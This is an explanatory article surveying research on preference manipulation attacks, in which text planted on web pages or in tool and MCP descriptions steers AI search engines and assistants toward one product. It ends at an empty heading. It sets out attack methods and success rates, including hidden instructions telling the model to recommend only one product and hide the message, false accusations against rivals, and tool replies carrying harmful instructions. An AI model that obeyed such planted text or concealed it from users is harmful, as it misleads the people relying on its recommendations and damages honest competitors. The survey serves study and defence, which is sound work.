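# Preference manipulation attacks: adversarial search engine optimization against AI search and plugins

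## What is a preference manipulation attack?

A preference manipulation attack is text that someone places on a web page, or in the description of a software tool, to make a large language model (LLM) favour their product over its competitors. LLMs are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and companies now also use them to choose among third-party products and services, such as which camera to recommend or which travel service to book through. Whoever writes a camera's web page therefore writes part of what the model reads before it chooses. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, then at ETH Zurich, named the attack and tested it on commercial systems in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), which they first released in June 2024.

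In the paper's opening example, a user asks an AI search engine to choose between Sony's Alpha 7 IV camera and the SicPix 780, a nonexistent camera that the researchers advertise on their own website. The search engine looks up both names. Sony's site mentions a 33-megapixel image sensor, while the researchers' page contains a message telling the language model to recommend only the SicPix. The search engine then recommends the SicPix. A person visiting such a page may not notice the message, because the attacker can write it in tiny white letters on a white background, next to ordinary sales text.

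### How the text reaches the model

In an LLM search engine, a large language model sends queries to a search index, reads the results and writes one answer. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) describes the steps in a design based on Microsoft's Bing chatbot at the time. A model first breaks the user's request into simpler queries. A conventional search engine answers each query with a ranked list of pages. A model may then summarize each page, and finally a model writes the reply, citing the pages it drew on. The model's context at that last step is all the text it is given, including the user's request, the operator's standing instructions and the retrieved text.

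The amount of a page's text that enters the model's context varies. Nestaas and colleagues found that Bing Copilot, the successor to that chatbot, received at most 400 characters of a page in one type of search result and thousands in another, so they kept their test pages short.

Plugin selection works on the same principle. A plugin, or tool, is an outside function that a language model can call, and the model chooses it by reading its name and description. In an example from Nestaas and colleagues, a user wants to fly from San Francisco to New York in a week, and the model's context lists two travel plugins with descriptions written by their owners. One offers to find flights and the other guarantees the cheapest travel. The model chooses the one that promises the cheapest travel, calls it with the airports and date, and passes the flight it returns on to the user. This example involves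 no attack, but the model still relies on the owner's claim without comparing prices.

### Who attacks, and with what

In their threat model (the statement of what an adversary can do and wants to do), the attacker owns one of the competing products and controls only the wording of its page or plugin description. The model's inner workings, the user's request and the rivals' pages are out of reach, which security researchers call black-box access. The attacker may want money, through extra visitors and sales, or may have an ideological reason to show the user a particular piece of misinformation. Often the attacker will also want the user to notice nothing. Rivals can use the same methods, and Nestaas and colleagues argue that this puts sellers in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by attacking but all lose when all attack.

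The attack relies on the attacker's text already being in the assistant's context. To get there, a plugin must be listed in a store that the assistant uses, while a web page needs search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of changing a page so that it ranks higher in search. Nestaas and colleagues did not study this step, but they did check how high a page must rank. They asked Bing Copilot about popular topics of 2023 and looked up the ordinary Bing rank of every page it read. In half of the searches, Copilot read at least one page ranked below tenth place, which a person would not have seen on the first page of results. The attacker's page therefore need not be prominent, but it must still rank above the many pages that Copilot never reads.

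Text added to sway the model could also change whether the search engine retrieves the page at all. *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) offers preliminary evidence that this effect is small, since the added texts did not much alter the numerical representations used to match pages to queries. Most researchers still set the problem aside. According to *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), it has become standard in this field to compare methods on a fixed set of retrieved pages. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) describes a benchmark built to close this gap, in which researchers publish pages for 80 invented brands on the real web and observe how AI search engines rank them.

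### The forms of the attack

The most direct form is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in material it should only read. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) explained in *Not what you've signed up for* that this works because retrieved data and instructions both reach the model as text in the same context, which blurs the line between them. Pfrommer and colleagues suggest that training models to follow instructions may also make them respond to anything that resembles a user's instruction, wherever it appears. Nestaas and colleagues found prompt injection the most effective form against search engines. Their texts typically told the model to mention only one product and not to reveal that it had been told to. Some also imitated the formatting that separates search results from the operator's own messages.

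In a softer form of the attack, the attacker greets the model and praises the product. Nestaas and colleagues report that this sometimes worked without any explicit instruction. The two forms are not clearly separate, though, because their sample greeting still includes a request to hide the message from the user.

Other texts disparage competitors. One described rival cameras as a threat to the user. A plugin description accused the makers of all other news plugins of human trafficking and money laundering. For plugins, ordinary advertising such as "best source of news" did not sway the model, but extreme accusations did. Nestaas and colleagues conclude that extreme claims work without any instruction to pick the plugin. Their printed sample is weak evidence for this because it ends by telling the model to use only the attacker's plugin.

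Finally, in an external attack, text on one page promotes or suppresses a different page. The researchers invented a newspaper, the Nachmittag Post, and placed text on an unrelated news page to make Bing Copilot cite only the newspaper or leave it out. A seller who uses this method can keep the text off their main website and deny involvement.

### Persuasion without hijacking

Suppose again that the user has asked for a camera recommendation. An injected instruction to recommend only one particular camera replaces the user's task. If the page instead falsely claims that its camera is the best on the market, the model still compares the candidates and recommends one, but it relies on bad evidence. A model that had learned to ignore every instruction in retrieved text could still be misled by this claim. It also can't disregard all claims on product pages, because those pages are where it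 finds facts about the products.

The manipulation is also hard to detect from the finished recommendation alone because, as Pfrommer and colleagues point out, nobody knows what the correct order would have been without the altered page. A chatbot's recommendation of the wrong coffee machine looks like a normal answer, whereas instructions for a bomb are a visible failure.

Models and people differ somewhat in what persuades them. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) gave models contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer, along with two passages from real websites that disagreed. They counted how often the model's answer sided with each passage. Adding scientific references or more information to a passage either had no effect on how often the model sided with it or slightly lowered that rate.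 Adding an opening line saying that the text was about the question raised the rate substantially. Most of the models, though not GPT-4, also sided more often with passages that more closely resembled the question. The study tested 2023 models choosing between two passages, so the findings may not hold for current systems. Nestaas and colleagues saw the same tendency in search, however, where attack texts did better when they overlapped with the user's own words.

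This only appears to conflict with the advice in *GEO*, because the two groups measured different things. Aggarwal and colleagues found in that paper that citations, quotations and statistics raised a source's visibility by up to 40%. One of their main measures is the share of an answer's words in sentences that cite the source, and a variant gives earlier sentences more weight. A page can supply many words to an answer that does not take its side, so Wan and colleagues' measure is more relevant to a seller who wants the recommendation.

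### What differs from ordinary search optimization

Ordinary SEO mostly consists of promoting one's own page. Website owners write descriptive addresses and image captions, which search engines encourage, or use forbidden "black-hat" methods, such as stuffing pages with keywords and building networks of sites that link to each other. Demoting a rival's page is much harder. In their 2024 preprint, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr knew of no clear way to do it except by removing links to the page or, indirectly, by promoting it with black-hat methods in the hope that the search engine would penalize it.

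An LLM search engine puts competitors' texts in one context, and the model reads them all before it writes a single answer. A page that calls another website unsafe can therefore make the model less likely to recommend that website. A high search rank also matters less, because an attacker's text might influence the answer from anywhere in the context.

### Is it always illegitimate?

Nestaas and colleagues doubt that all text of this kind counts as black-hat SEO. In their example, a user searches for "the best and cheapest smartphone" and a shop's page says that it sells the best and cheapest smartphones. The matching words make the search engine likely to recommend the shop, even if the claim is false or other pages are more relevant. But matching a page to customers' search terms is accepted practice in SEO, and such claims are common in advertising. To forbid them, a search engine would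 have to check whether the phones really are the best and cheapest.

Search companies have since partly defined what counts as manipulation. In July 2024, Microsoft warned website owners that attempting prompt injection on Bing's language models could get their sites demoted or removed from the results (Search Engine Roundtable, *Prompt Injection Added To Bing Webmaster Guidelines*, 2024). Microsoft revised the guidelines again in February 2026 (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft Updates Bing Webmaster Guidelines (A Bit)*, 2026). According to Search Engine Journal, the new version has a full section on prompt injection and AI manipulation, and a rule against "artificially engineered language" that covers content designed to trigger citations or AI responses. Google now treats attempts to manipulate AI-written answers in its search as spam. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially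 cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) dates this clarification to 15 May 2026 and notes that it extends existing rules without adding new ones.

A hidden message to the model clearly breaks these rules, but the smartphone page remains a doubtful case. Bing's wording could cover it, but such a broad reading could also cover much of generative engine optimization (GEO), the now common practice of editing content so that AI-written answers show it more prominently. Aggarwal and colleagues tested several GEO methods, including rewriting a page in a more persuasive and authoritative tone and replacing qualitative discussion with statistics wherever possible. These two methods are questionable only if the statements are untrue, so the intention to influence a model cannot distinguish manipulation from good writing. Truth would be a better test, but it is the hardest one for a search engine to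 apply.

### Precursors and contemporaries

The idea that injected text could serve as advertising is older than the term "preference manipulation attack". In 2023, Greshake and colleagues described "Prompts as SEO" and also got Bing's chatbot to avoid using The New York Times as a source. They tested the chatbot's sidebar in the Edge browser, which reads whatever page the user has open, and kept their test pages on their own computers to avoid contaminating the public web. They reported example conversations but no success rates. Later that year, Aggarwal and colleagues measured visibility systematically and tested their methods on the commercial search engine Perplexity, but they wrote for website owners who wanted more visibility and did not treat the methods as attacks.

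In *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024) asked Llama-2 to recommend an affordable coffee machine from a list of ten invented ones. They used an algorithm to alter a string of characters in one machine's entry, step by step, until the model put that machine first, although at $199 it was a poor fit for the request. The resulting string is mostly gibberish. The algorithm needs access to the model's weights, so they chose Llama-2, whose developer had published them. They did not test any commercial search engine.

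Pfrommer and colleagues used a second language model to propose readable prompt injections and refine them over several rounds. They used these injections to promote the lowest-ranked of eight real products in each of 50 categories. When they put altered pages online and gave the links to Perplexity's online model, the promoted products rose by almost three places on average.

Other researchers therefore also tested deployed systems with black-box access, but Nestaas and colleagues let the search engines find the pages through their own searches, usually with the researchers' domain named in the request. They also extended the attack to plugins. The bigger difference is that they let several sellers attack at once. Kumar and Lakkaraju, like Pfrommer and colleagues, altered one competitor's text at a time and left the rest unchanged. That design shows how much a lone attacker can gain, but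 not how that gain changes when competitors attack too.

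## How far can text on a web page change what an AI search engine recommends?

When only one seller attacks, a few lines of text can make an AI search engine recommend an unknown product about as often as established brands. Nestaas and colleagues showed this in 2024, but they told the search engine which website to look at. Studies from 2026 suggest that getting the search engine to retrieve a page is a serious obstacle, though attackers can overcome it much more easily by publishing on sites the search engine already favours.

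### How the 2024 tests worked

Nestaas and colleagues filled 50 pages on their lab's own domain, spylab.ai, with invented cameras, books and news stories, and put attack text on some of them. They then asked Bing Copilot or Perplexity to recommend a product. The pages were too obscure to turn up in an ordinary search, so each request listed the products and told the search engine to look for the invented ones on spylab.ai. This setup kept the fake products out of other people's results and let them change one page at a time, but it assumed that the attacker's page ranks well. The researchers acknowledge that wording requests this way may bias the results, since real users rarely do so.

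The researchers scored the answers automatically, counting a product as recommended if the answer contained a phrase such as "I recommend" followed by the product's name, and as cited if the answer linked to the product's page. The difference matters because these search engines often cite every page once in an opening summary before choosing a product. The researchers checked hundreds of answers by hand and found the automatic scoring imperfect but accurate enough.

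The tests used the 2024 version of Copilot, and Perplexity with models such as Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the success rates below may not hold for current systems.

### One attacker against real and invented rivals

In the main camera test, Copilot had to choose among three real cameras and several invented ones. It recommended invented cameras without attack text 34.0% of the time and the one with attack text 59.4% of the time. The attack raised the invented camera's rate by a factor of 1.75, which the paper calls nearly double. Copilot recommended the real cameras, from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, 57.9% of the time. The 1.5-point lead over the real cameras is too small to mean much, but matching famous brands is a large gain for an invented camera.

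The paper labels the two rates "before attack" and "after attack", but both seem to come from searches that included an attack. According to the appendix, at least one invented camera always carried attack text, so the 34.0% would be the rate for unaltered cameras listed beside an altered one. Since an attack can also make rivals less likely to be recommended, the comparison may exaggerate the gain.

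Nestaas and colleagues presumed that the real cameras started ahead because the model recognized their brands. A later paper, *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026), supports this. It uses 24 questions and four models to compare versions of the same page that differ only in the names on them. Pages with the original brand and product ranked 0.44 places higher, on a five-place scale, than the same pages under an invented brand. Among real brands, better-known and lesser-known ones did not differ significantly in rank. An unknown seller therefore starts with a modest handicap.

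In another test, which used only fictional cameras, Copilot recommended both of two comparable cameras every time when there was no attack. When one page carried attack text, Copilot recommended the camera on that page 2.5 times as often as the other. Copilot had already been recommending the attacker's camera every time, so the rival's rate must have fallen to 40% or less. A seller can therefore use the attack to reduce a competitor's recommendations even when it doesn't increase its own.

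The user's wording also affected the outcome. When the user asked for the best camera and the attack text called its camera the best one to buy, the answer named only the attacker's camera 36% of the time, compared with 0% to 9% otherwise. Nestaas and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between the two texts. However, asking which camera is "the best one to buy" also requests a single name, and the researchers found that Copilot was more selective with this phrasing. The test does not separate the two explanations.

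### A test on real pages

To check that the attack did not depend on naming a domain, the researchers used their lab's official website and its GitHub page, which both already ranked in the top five results of a search for the lab. They added a footnote to the GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the lab, then asked the search engine for information about the lab without telling it where to look.

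| Search engine | Answers that repeated the footnote's claim | Answers that did not cite the official website |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity, default model | 8 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Perplexity with Claude 3 Opus | 7 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Perplexity with GPT-4o | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Bing Copilot | 5 of 5 | not counted |

The Perplexity models repeated the footnote's sentence as instructed, while Copilot made the same claim in its own words. Claude 3 Opus still cited the official website in five answers, but four of those citations were warnings not to trust it. Copilot normally leaves the official website out of answers to this question, so its omission here is not evidence that the footnote had an effect.

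This is the paper's best evidence that the attack works in an ordinary search, but the numbers are small and the case was favourable, because few pages compete to describe one research lab compared with the thousands that compete to sell cameras. Even so, each Perplexity model read the attacking GitHub page in only seven or eight of its ten runs, and the researchers counted only those runs.

### Attacks from a different page

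External attacks were less reliable on Bing. When the researchers tried to make Copilot cite only their invented newspaper, the Nachmittag Post, external attacks succeeded at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, Copilot did not mention the page that contained the attack text, so the user had no sign of where the bias came from.

The attack probably succeeded less often because it had the harder goal of removing every other newspaper from the answer. When the researchers used one page to suppress a single news story on another, they succeeded about as often as with direct attacks. The attacks on a single story were easier to notice, because the attacking page was itself a story calling the other one a hoax. On Perplexity, external attacks on invented booksellers worked more often than the newspaper attacks had on Bing.

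Success also depended on the attacking page's position among the pages the model read. The attack promoting the Nachmittag Post worked best from the last of four positions, and attacks to promote or suppress the newspaper did worst from the two middle positions. On Perplexity, the last position was never the worst. Copilot reads pages in roughly Bing's ranking order (the correlation was 0.84), so the last page it reads usually ranks below the others. An attacker may therefore do better by ranking just high enough for the model to read the page than by ranking first.

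### Disclosure and reproducibility

Nestaas and colleagues told the affected companies about the attacks in March 2024 and waited 90 days before publishing. Microsoft acknowledged the problem and changed Bing to counter it. The paper does not report whether the attacks still worked afterwards.

The researchers do not expect anyone to reproduce their exact figures. Besides Microsoft's changes, the models' answers vary from run to run, and search indexes change constantly. On 11 April 2024, Copilot also began receiving their pages in a type of search result that allows longer extracts. However, the researchers used simple attack texts and did not look for the strongest ones, so a determined attacker might have done better at the time.

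### Will the search engine read the page?

The 2024 tests did not show whether a new seller's page would reach the model. In half of the sampled searches, Copilot read a page ranked below tenth place, but those searches were about popular topics such as films and stadiums, not products.

Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation*, studied the whole path from query to answer. They collected 1,000 cases in which a website had used a conventional black-hat method and had appeared in Google's first 50 results. The methods included keyword stuffing, link farms and cloaking (showing Google's crawler a different page from the one visitors see). They sent the same queries to nine AI search engines. Four were commercial (ChatGPT with GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5, Perplexity's Sonar and Komo), and five were open-source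 systems that used GPT-4o mini to write their answers.

On average, the AI search engines kept 99.78% of these websites out of their answers. In 15.7% of cases they ran no search. When they did search, 98.2% of the websites did not appear in the results, and the models left out 85.2% of those that did. One reason is that AI search engines rewrite the user's query, while black-hat pages often target an exact phrase. When Chen and colleagues sent the rewritten queries to Google, 98.16% of them no longer brought up the original website.

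Chen and colleagues counted a website as blocked if it failed to appear for any reason, so the 99.78% figure includes websites that the search engines did not recognize as spam. ChatGPT, for example, ran no search for 75.8% of the queries, mostly because it mistook them for statements. Some websites may also have ranked low among Google's first 50 results, where a system that reads only the top few would miss them even without any defence.

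In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues wrote pages for AI search engines. They built 450 small websites, each promoting a different brand of the same type of product, and divided them into nine equal groups. Seven groups each used a new technique, one used a conventional black-hat method, and one was left plain for comparison. The two most effective techniques were breaking the text into shorter paragraphs and filling the page with queries that the search engine was likely to generate from the user's request. Chen and colleagues report that these doubled the manipulation rate compared with the plain pages.

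That doubling is relative, because the published percentages are each group's share of all successful pages, not the chance that a given page succeeds. On Perplexity, pages with shorter paragraphs made up 28.1% of the test pages retrieved and pages filled with likely queries made up 19.8%, against 7.3% for plain pages. On the open-source system Perplexica, however, the pages filled with queries did worse than plain ones. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the test websites, so the experiment has no results for them. Chen and colleagues also left out prompt injection.

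The two results are compatible because the pages faced different obstacles. In the first experiment, old spam pages had to compete with the whole web, and nearly all failed before the model could read them. In the second, the request restricted the search to the researchers' own domain, so the test pages competed only with one another. Like the 2024 camera tests, the second experiment shows what wording can do for a page that is already being considered.

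### Bad recommendations without manipulation

AI search engines can also recommend fraudulent shops that were built to deceive people, not to influence a language model. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test by the company Podqi, which asked chatbots where to buy products from about 151 brands. Risky websites, such as shops impersonating real retailers, appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that showed such a website, 57% recommended it and 9% warned the shopper against it. The report gives no evidence that the shops contained text aimed at the chatbots. Shops built to deceive people could produce the same result if the search engine retrieved them and the model failed to spot the fraud.

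### Deliberate manipulation on the live web

Companies have also tried to influence AI assistants on purpose. In February, Microsoft (2026) described websites with "Summarize with AI" buttons that open the visitor's assistant with a request already typed in. Besides asking for a summary, the request contains a hidden instruction to remember the company as a trusted source, which could bias later conversations. Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 such prompts from 31 real businesses in links sent by email. Free software makes the buttons easy to add.

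When a user clicks one of these buttons, the text reaches the assistant as the user's own message, whereas the attacks of 2024 placed it in a retrieved page. Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. It reports that their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

Individual examples of successful manipulation through search are easy to find. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) mentions a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. But a single success doesn't show how often such attempts fail.

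Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) provide a better measure in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. In April 2026 they published 27 articles on public platforms that AI search engines often cite, such as Medium and YouTube. The articles covered a made-up concept, an invented product and a matter of opinion. They contained no instructions to the model, but each included distinctive phrases or numbers that the researchers could look for in later answers. Within seven days, eight of the ten AI search engines tested had cited an article about the made-up concept.

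The invented product did much worse than the made-up concept. Only three of the ten search engines cited it. From the day of the first citation, 36.4% of their answers cited one of the product articles, but only 4.7% (4 of 85) repeated any of the distinctive details. For the made-up concept, the figures were 62.9% and 32.2%. Liu and colleagues suggest that existing material on a topic dilutes the effect of a new article. A made-up concept has no such competition, but a question about what to buy usually has a great deal, so the high rate for the concept is a poor guide to product recommendations. Liu and colleagues do not claim that their method can reliably change those recommendations. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) uses the term "data void" for topics on which a search finds little or nothing, and tests fabricated claims designed to exploit them.

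Their study also shows how much the choice of website matters. In a separate test, articles on a self-hosted WordPress site received no citations within a week, even after 40 posts. A seller who puts the text on their own domain, as the researchers did in 2024, is in the same position. But 15 of the 22 publishing platforms that Liu and colleagues tested had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting. They also paid a vendor $14 to promote a fabricated research topic. The vendor published 13 posts, and one AI search engine cited one of them within an hour. Because this was a single purchase, it doesn't show how often the service works.

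Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, traced this trade on a much larger scale in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company, then used the accounts that published them to find others posting in coordination. They identified 1,985 accounts with an estimated 466,357 promotional articles on three platforms. Many of the articles rank products and put the client first. On Bilibili, the main platform in the study, the typical account had nine followers, so the articles depend on search engines and AI assistants to reach readers.

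In October 2026, Tang and colleagues asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, the shopping questions these articles target. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the pages the assistants cited. Counting every page that names the client raises the share to 20%, but some of those pages are genuine coverage. In a second set of 334 answers, the assistants named the network's clients 52% of the time and the leading brands in the same categories 68% of the time.

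The naming rates alone do not prove that paid articles influence the answers, because an assistant might name a client that is already popular. Tang and colleagues acknowledge this later in the paper, although their abstract presents the rates as proof. Clients with more articles were no more likely to appear in the answers. The evidence is stronger for a bicycle brand that the network had named in 1,185 articles, many of which ranked bicycle makers as "one king and four queens" with the client as king. When the researchers asked Baidu's assistant Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it repeated this unusual hierarchy in two of three answers, and over half of the pages it cited had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

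The effect of paid articles is easiest to see with a fictitious product, which has no reputation of its own. Tang and colleagues cite a Chinese consumer-rights broadcast from March 2026 in which a GEO service, within days, got major assistants to recommend such a product as the best in its category.

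## How far can a tool's description change which tool an AI assistant picks?

Editing a tool's description can make an assistant that never chose the tool choose it more than nine times out of ten. Nestaas and colleagues showed this in 2024 with a few plugins, and researchers have since run similar tests on newer models. Tool makers also avoid the problem of getting retrieved, which stops most web pages, because a tool's description is normally in the model's context once a user has connected the tool.

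### The 2024 plugin tests

Nestaas and colleagues wrote functions described as fetching news or flight schedules, and offered them to GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and the three versions of Claude 3. In the news test, most tools used a single source, such as the BBC or CNN, while one "neutral" tool was described as collecting news from several. The attacker changed only the description of their own tool. Because the descriptions named real news organizations, the researchers never made the tools public.

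With an attack in its description, one news tool became up to 7.2 times more likely to be chosen than the other news tools. In some cases, adding an attack raised a tool's selection rate from 0% to over 90%. The paper does not give the number of trials, so it is hard to tell how precise either figure is.

A seller's potential gain depended on which tool the model chose by default. Claude 3 Opus normally chose the neutral tool, so a single-source tool had little to lose by attacking, and one attack was enough to override the default. GPT-4 Turbo mostly ignored the neutral tool and preferred the single-source ones. Claude 3 Opus called only one tool per request, but GPT-4 Turbo could call several, so one tool could gain without taking the request from another.

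### Praise and accusation

In these tests, accusations against rival tool makers worked but ordinary advertising did not. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus chose a tool that praised itself about as often as tools with no advertising. The accusing text also said that the rivals earned money from every call, which gave the model a moral reason to avoid them that praise for one tool does not provide. The printed example also orders the model to use only the attacker's tool, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the accusations.

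Users are unlikely to notice either kind of text. Someone who asks for the news still gets news, and the assistant often does not show why it called one tool rather than another. An attacker in search has to instruct the model not to mention the message, but a tool description can usually omit that instruction.

### From plugins to MCP

Many assistants now connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in late 2024. Developers publish MCP servers, programs that each offer one or more tools, and users add these servers to their assistants. The model still chooses among the tools mainly by reading what developers wrote about them.

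Many of these tools do the same job. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, analysed records of 367,174 tools from five public registries. After removing duplicates and incomplete records, they found 288 tools for sending email, 169 of which had the same name, "send_email". *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes preference manipulation because, when many tools are interchangeable, an attacker can get their own tool picked even if a safer one is available.

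Even when a registry lists many email tools, a given assistant may have only one. The attack matters only if the user has connected competing tools, or if the system searches a large collection and gives the model a shortlist. In the second case, the attacker must also get onto the shortlist, and *MCP-38* lists descriptions packed with common search terms as one way to do so.

### Does praise work after all?

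Later studies found that praise alone can be very effective. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) took 258 requests from a public benchmark and gave the model two copies of the tool each request needed. The copies took the same inputs and did the same thing, but one had an edited description. The researchers ran each request in both orders, for 516 trials, because order strongly affects which tool is picked. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the first tool in 80.2% of trials and the second in 13.6%.

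GPT-4.1 used a tool 4.41 times as often as an unedited copy when the tool's description included a sentence calling it the most effective one for its purpose. The ratio was 3.02 when the sentence only told the model to call the tool whenever possible, and 7.48 when the sentence did both. These tests separate the effect of persuasion from that of instruction much better than the 2024 tests did.

Less boastful claims also worked on some models. GPT-4.1 used a tool 4.28 times as often when its description said it was actively maintained, and 1.43 times as often when it said Google had developed it. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, responded to praise but not to Google's name. Across all ten models in the study, the tool whose description contained both praise and an instruction had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for the original. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini was the most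 affected and never correctly used the original in this comparison.

In *MPMA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker with more competitors, five servers that had the same function and paraphrased descriptions. They tested five models on eight types of MCP server, such as weather and web search, with ten requests for each type. Adding a sentence that called the attacker's tool the best in the world made the models pick it for every request in almost all combinations of model and server type.

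Users and registry staff can read MCP descriptions, and a claim to be the "best tool" might make them suspicious. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rewrite the descriptions in subtler advertising styles, including invented expert endorsements. An algorithm then altered and combined the drafts over several rounds, keeping those that looked least suspicious. Language-model judges flagged 37.5% of the "best tool" descriptions and 10% of the unaltered ones, but at most 5% of the disguised advertisements in any style.

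The disguise made the attack less reliable. Averaged over the four styles, the attacker's server won 92% of requests with Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 22% with GPT-4o. The researchers compare these rates with a baseline of 16.7%, which assumes that each of six servers is equally likely to be picked. They did not measure this baseline, and the effect of order on GPT-4.1 suggests that it may be wrong, so GPT-4o's 22% is weak evidence of any effect. Order is less likely to explain the near-perfect results for open praise, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet often passed over the subtler versions.

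In *MCPXKIT*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) report lower success rates for open praise. They added a tool that claimed to be the "best" option alongside each of four existing tools and ran each test ten times. The attack succeeded in 70%, 90%, 80% and 50% of runs. The paper describes this as above 70%, which is true of the average but not of every tool. Claiming that the existing tool was out of date and telling the model to use the new one worked better, succeeding in 80% to 100% of runs. Like the 2024 sample, this attack combines a false claim about a rival with an instruction.

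| Study | Models | Competing tools | Trials | Effect of praise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nestaas and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus | News and flight tools with different sources | Not stated | No advantage |
| Faghih and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | One identical tool | 516 | Used 4.41 times as often |
| Wang and colleagues | Five models, including GPT-4o | Five tools with the same function | 10 per model and server type | Chosen almost every time |
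| Guo and colleagues | Not named | An existing tool | 10 per tool | Succeeded in 50% to 90% of runs |

Differences between the competing tools probably explain much of the disagreement. In 2024 the tools offered different things, so the model had a reason to prefer one or several sources regardless of the advertising. When the model chooses between two copies of the same tool, it has no such reason, and one extra sentence can determine which one it picks. The wording also differed: the 2024 text praised a news source, while the later texts praised the tool itself.

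Newer models may be easier to influence, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o is only slightly newer than GPT-4 Turbo and usually picked the openly praised tool. All four studies also use similar measures, mainly counting which tool the model called. The kind of competition could explain the difference, but this is untested because no study tried the same sentence on both kinds. The 2024 finding that praise is not enough does not hold where tools are nearly identical, as many MCP tools are.

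### Inputs and position

Developers can change more than praise. Li and colleagues tested ordinary differences in wording on five models from 2026, including GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each comparison offered two, three or five tools that differed in one respect: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the parameters (the inputs the tool takes). The researchers used 50 requests for each of five tasks and balanced the order of the tools.

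They then estimated the effect of each change separately from that of position. In their statistical model, a tool's chance of selection is proportional to e^(β + γ) if it has the favoured wording and to e^γ if it does not, where γ depends on the tool's place in the list. If two tools have equally good positions, the odds of selecting the one with the favoured wording are therefore e^β to 1. In tests with three tools, the median size of β among the statistically clear effects was 3.82 for parameters (odds of about 46 to 1) and 1.48 for server names (about 4 to 1).

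Small differences in a tool's parameters had large effects on how often models chose it. When an email tool's address field was named "recipient_id", the models chose it only 1% to 10% of the time over an otherwise identical tool that used "to". With the name "receiver", the rate was 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" looks like a request for an account number, which the user had not supplied. Descriptions that explained the inputs raised selection rates in most comparisons, and none of the clear effects were in the opposite direction.

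When two tools for placing orders differed only in a name, all five models chose the first one listed in at least 92% of trials. Position mattered less when the tools differed in several ways, as real competitors usually do. When the user asked for a copy to go to a second person and only one tool could do this, all five models chose that tool every time, even when it was listed second.

The experiment shows that a developer can influence which tool a model picks without writing anything false, and that a scan for boastful language would miss some of the most effective changes. Because the experiment included no praise or attacks, it does not show whether 2026 models are still swayed by a description that calls its tool the best.

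### Winning the choice and doing harm

A seller who wants only traffic succeeds once the model calls the tool. The user may lose nothing. In tests by Faghih and colleagues, GPT-4.1 handled 78.9% of requests correctly when one tool's description contained both praise and an instruction, against 81.0% when the two tools' descriptions were identical. The competitor then bears the loss. Wang and colleagues estimate that open praise could divert about $248,000 a year among web search servers alone, but they guessed the main inputs, such as the share of installations that pay for ten searches a day (1%).

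A malicious tool can do more once the model has called it. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) placed a copy of a genuine tool beside the original and added a claim that the copy was the best tool in the world. They counted the attack as successful only if the copy then achieved a further goal. In one version, the copy requested an unnecessary input, the model's name. In two others, its reply contained harmful instructions, such as changing a phone number in a file, presented either as a message from the user or as a way to fix an error.

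GPT-5 supplied the unnecessary input in 86.25% of cases, so it must have chosen the praised tool at least that often. The versions with harmful instructions succeeded in 0% and 1.25% of cases. GPT-5 seems to have called the tool in those versions too and then ignored its instructions, since the same kinds of reply also failed almost every time in tests without praise.

GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern. The harmful instructions succeeded in 50% and 53.75% of cases, but the request for an unnecessary input succeeded in only 5%. The model revealed the information in 95% of cases when no genuine tool was available, so reluctance to reveal it doesn't explain the low rate. The extra input may instead have led the model to choose the genuine tool, which would fit the finding by Li and colleagues that parameters affect selection. If so, asking for too much can stop a model from choosing an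 attacker's tool that it would otherwise have chosen because of the praise.

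## Do sellers have reason to attack one another, and what would stop them?

A seller whose rivals attack has a reason to attack too, because AI search engines favoured attackers over honest sellers when both were present. Whether all sellers then lose depends on what they want from the answer and on how the model reacts to several attacks at once. Existing defences stop many attacks, but they catch hidden instructions and obvious sales talk much better than subtle persuasion.

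### Tests with several attackers

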